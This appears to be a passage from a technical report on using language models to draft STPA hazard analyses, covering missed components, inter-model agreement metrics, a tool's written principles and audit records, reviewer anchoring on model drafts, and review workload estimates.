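In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, Chen and Fleming (2026) measured how often models miss components by having several of them list the sensors, controllers and actuators in 100 patents. The models found 65.6% of the components on average with one prompt, and 92.1% when the answers to four differently worded prompts were merged.

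If the four prompts had missed components independently, together they would have found 98.6%. They actually found fewer, which suggests that some components are hard to find however the prompt is worded. A component that every prompt misses gets no slots, so nobody examines its commands.

A patent also describes its system in writing, but some parts of a control structure are not written down. In Volvo's quarry, the engineers' blueprints omitted a manager's wave of the hand, and repeatedly prompting a language model about the blueprints would not have revealed it.

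### How far do the models agree?

An engineer could run several models on the same system and look more closely where they disagree. But the measured disagreement depends on the rule for matching results. Meta-STPA's first version compared identifiers, so it reported complete disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller.

The current version compares words. It drops common words such as "the", then divides the number of words that two results share by the number of distinct words across the two. Suppose one model writes that the van "pulls over while a cyclist is beside the van" and another that it "pulls over with a bicycle next to the vehicle". Without the common words, the results share only "pulls" out of seven distinct words, or 14%. The tool requires 40% for a match, so it would treat them as different.

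As a check, the team also used sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. When two OpenAI models analysed Meta-STPA itself, the choice of method made a large difference.

| Type of result | Matches by shared words | Matches by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 26% | 87% |
| Hazards | 20% | 71% |
| Controllers | 75% | 79% |
| UCAs | 22% | 75% |
| Constraints | 16% | 58% |

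*Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats the embedding figures as an upper bound. Either method could also match results that mean opposite things. "Provides 'pull over' while a person is beneath the van" and "does not provide 'pull over' while a person is beneath the van" share nearly all their words, but only the first is a UCA that C-4 prevents. The same weakness affects studies that score a model's answers by their similarity to reference answers, as *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* does for a tool that combines STPA with FMEA. Even two models that do agree may have made the same mistake.

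### A result that did not replicate

Meta-STPA gives its model up to 29 written principles, which the team calls a constitution. Of these, 21 concern the analysis, such as the requirement that every constraint be testable. The team derived the other eight, which concern the tool's own records and security, by applying STPA to the tool.

In an early run, the tool's analysis of itself covered all eight of these subjects only when the model had the full constitution, which suggested that a stronger constitution made the analysis more complete. The effect disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with the settings fixed to reduce randomness. The analysis then covered six of the eight subjects with no constitution and three with the full one. Further runs suggested that most of the differences were random variation.

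The principles did help in another test, which used 20 requests the team wrote to provoke mistakes, such as inventing safety standards or skipping types of UCA. The 21 principles about the analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a list of general principles about being helpful and harmless made almost no difference. However, the team wrote both the principles and the scoring rules.

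An engineer who drafts an analysis once and likes the result could make the same mistake the team made with its early run. Repeating the draft shows which findings are stable, but a stable finding can still be wrong. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the same number of UCAs every time, which isn't evidence that its control structures were right.

### What the records add to an audit

Meta-STPA keeps two records of every analysis. The first lists the model, the tool's version, the command that started the run and the settings that affect randomness, including the seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. It also contains hashes of the system description and the constitution. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The second record lists the time, the step and hashes of the prompt and response for each request to the model.

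Suppose a van hits someone, and investigators ask why the analysis has no UCA for "move off". With these records, they could find out which model drafted the control structure and whether they have the same description the model was given. They could then check the description to see whether the model missed the command or the engineers left it out.

By default, the tool stores only hashes of prompts and responses, to protect confidential information. Investigators can use a hash to check that a copy is genuine, but they cannot recover the text from it. A company that wants its records to be useful after an accident should therefore turn on full-text storage. Running the analysis again may not reproduce the text, because some providers ignore the seed or change their models without notice.

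The tool also checks the finished analysis for problems such as missing links and vague wording. If it finds errors, it blocks the PDF and email versions until the engineer fixes them or records a reason for overriding the block. But these checks can miss invented figures. The van's analysts left the time limit T blank, whereas a model that has to make every constraint measurable may fill in "within 2 seconds", which would pass a check for vague wording even if nobody had a reason for choosing 2.

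The records also leave out what the reviewers thought. An audit would be more useful if engineers noted which drafts they rejected and which results they added themselves.

### How a draft may narrow the search

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a model's draft can make the final analysis worse, even if every entry in it is correct. The argument goes like this:

1. Models know a lot about standards but lack experience of how systems fail in use, and of how the surroundings change a danger.
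2. Engineers who read a draft first tend to think in its categories.
3. They spend most of their time checking what is in the draft, and little on what is missing.
4. If they think of a danger that the draft omits, they are more likely to doubt themselves and drop it.
5. Managers see that a draft takes minutes and allow less time for the analysis.
6. These effects multiply.

A draft for the van might focus on collisions in traffic. An engineer who carefully corrected each entry might never think of a child crawling under the van while it is parked.

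Siddique illustrates the argument with an engineer who would find 85% of a system's dangers alone and a model that would find 65%. The second to fifth premises reduce the engineer's ability to 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of what it would otherwise be. Of the dangers that the model missed, the engineer finds

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.09

Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or about 68%, which is 17 percentage points less than the engineer would find alone.

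Siddique chose these figures for illustration and did not measure them. The evidence for the separate effects comes mostly from other kinds of work. For example, in a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This supports the general concern, but nobody has yet run the controlled studies of safety engineers that Siddique calls for.

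The conclusion depends on how much of their ability to find dangers the engineer keeps when working from the model's draft. The engineer and the model together would match the engineer alone only if the engineer found at least 57% of the dangers the model missed, far more than the 9% in the example. The assumption about the third premise probably exaggerates the loss. It treats an engineer who spends 30% of the time looking for new dangers as having 30% of the ability to find them, but an engineer with a good draft doesn't have to spend time writing down the obvious ones.

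Siddique also compares several ways of working together.

| Way of working | Dangers found |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| The model drafts and an engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineers do the analysis and the model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then merge their results | 88% |
| An engineer drafts first and the model looks for gaps | 90% |

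The ranking is unreliable. With one engineer instead of three, the formula behind the 88% gives 84%, which is less than the engineer finds alone. That cannot be right, because adding a second list removes nothing from the first. Still, having engineers write their own list before they see the model's is a precaution that takes little effort, and it fits the evidence from Net-HARMS that pooling separate analyses improves the result.

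### Faster drafts and slower reviews

By the earlier estimate, a system with 20 control actions has 320 loss scenarios, which take 160 hours to write at half an hour each. Suppose a model drafts them all in minutes, an engineer reviews each in ten minutes, and rewriting a bad one still takes half an hour.

| Share that needs rewriting | Review | Rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53 hours | 32 hours | 85 hours |
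| 50% | 53 hours | 80 hours | 133 hours |
| 80% | 53 hours | 128 hours | 181 hours |

The first row is close to the acceptance rate for UCAs in the 2025 experiment, and the second is close to the results of the trials with ChatGPT. The third is a realistic possibility for weaker drafts. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios that models generated were valid. The totals don't include time to look for what the model missed.

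A longer draft also takes longer to review. If a model put 46 control actions in the diagram, there could be 736 scenarios, which would take about 123 hours to review, not counting any rewriting. The specialists who can judge the scenarios are often the people the team was already waiting for. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes expert workshops and review cycles as the bottleneck in the car industry's hazard analysis, and a faster first draft does not remove either of them.

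Reviewers can save time by concentrating on what models do badly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from the car industry's hazard analysis and risk assessment, and set aside 1,000 to test nine recent models, including GPT-5.5. When the models had examples to follow, they nearly always identified who was at risk. But none scored above 0.2 out of 1 for connecting the dangerous event to the particular driving situation, and the best chose the right safety level in only 53% of cases. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of dangerous cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety requirements from 15% to 41%.

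These cases all concern one malfunction, unintended drive force, and the task differs from STPA. But the weakness in handling situations is relevant, because whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context. It is also a reason not to let a model decide which results engineers can skip.

The control structure needs the most careful review, since a mistake there affects everything that follows. The van's analysts left out "move off", and a model working from their diagram would have filled every slot without exposing the omission. Engineers can check the diagram against the messages the driving computer accepts. They can also have several models each draft a control structure, then ask about any command that appears in only some of the drafts.

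A company could test its reviewers by deleting a few known dangers and one whole command from a draft, then counting how many the reviewers put back. The missing command is harder to notice because it leaves no empty slot.
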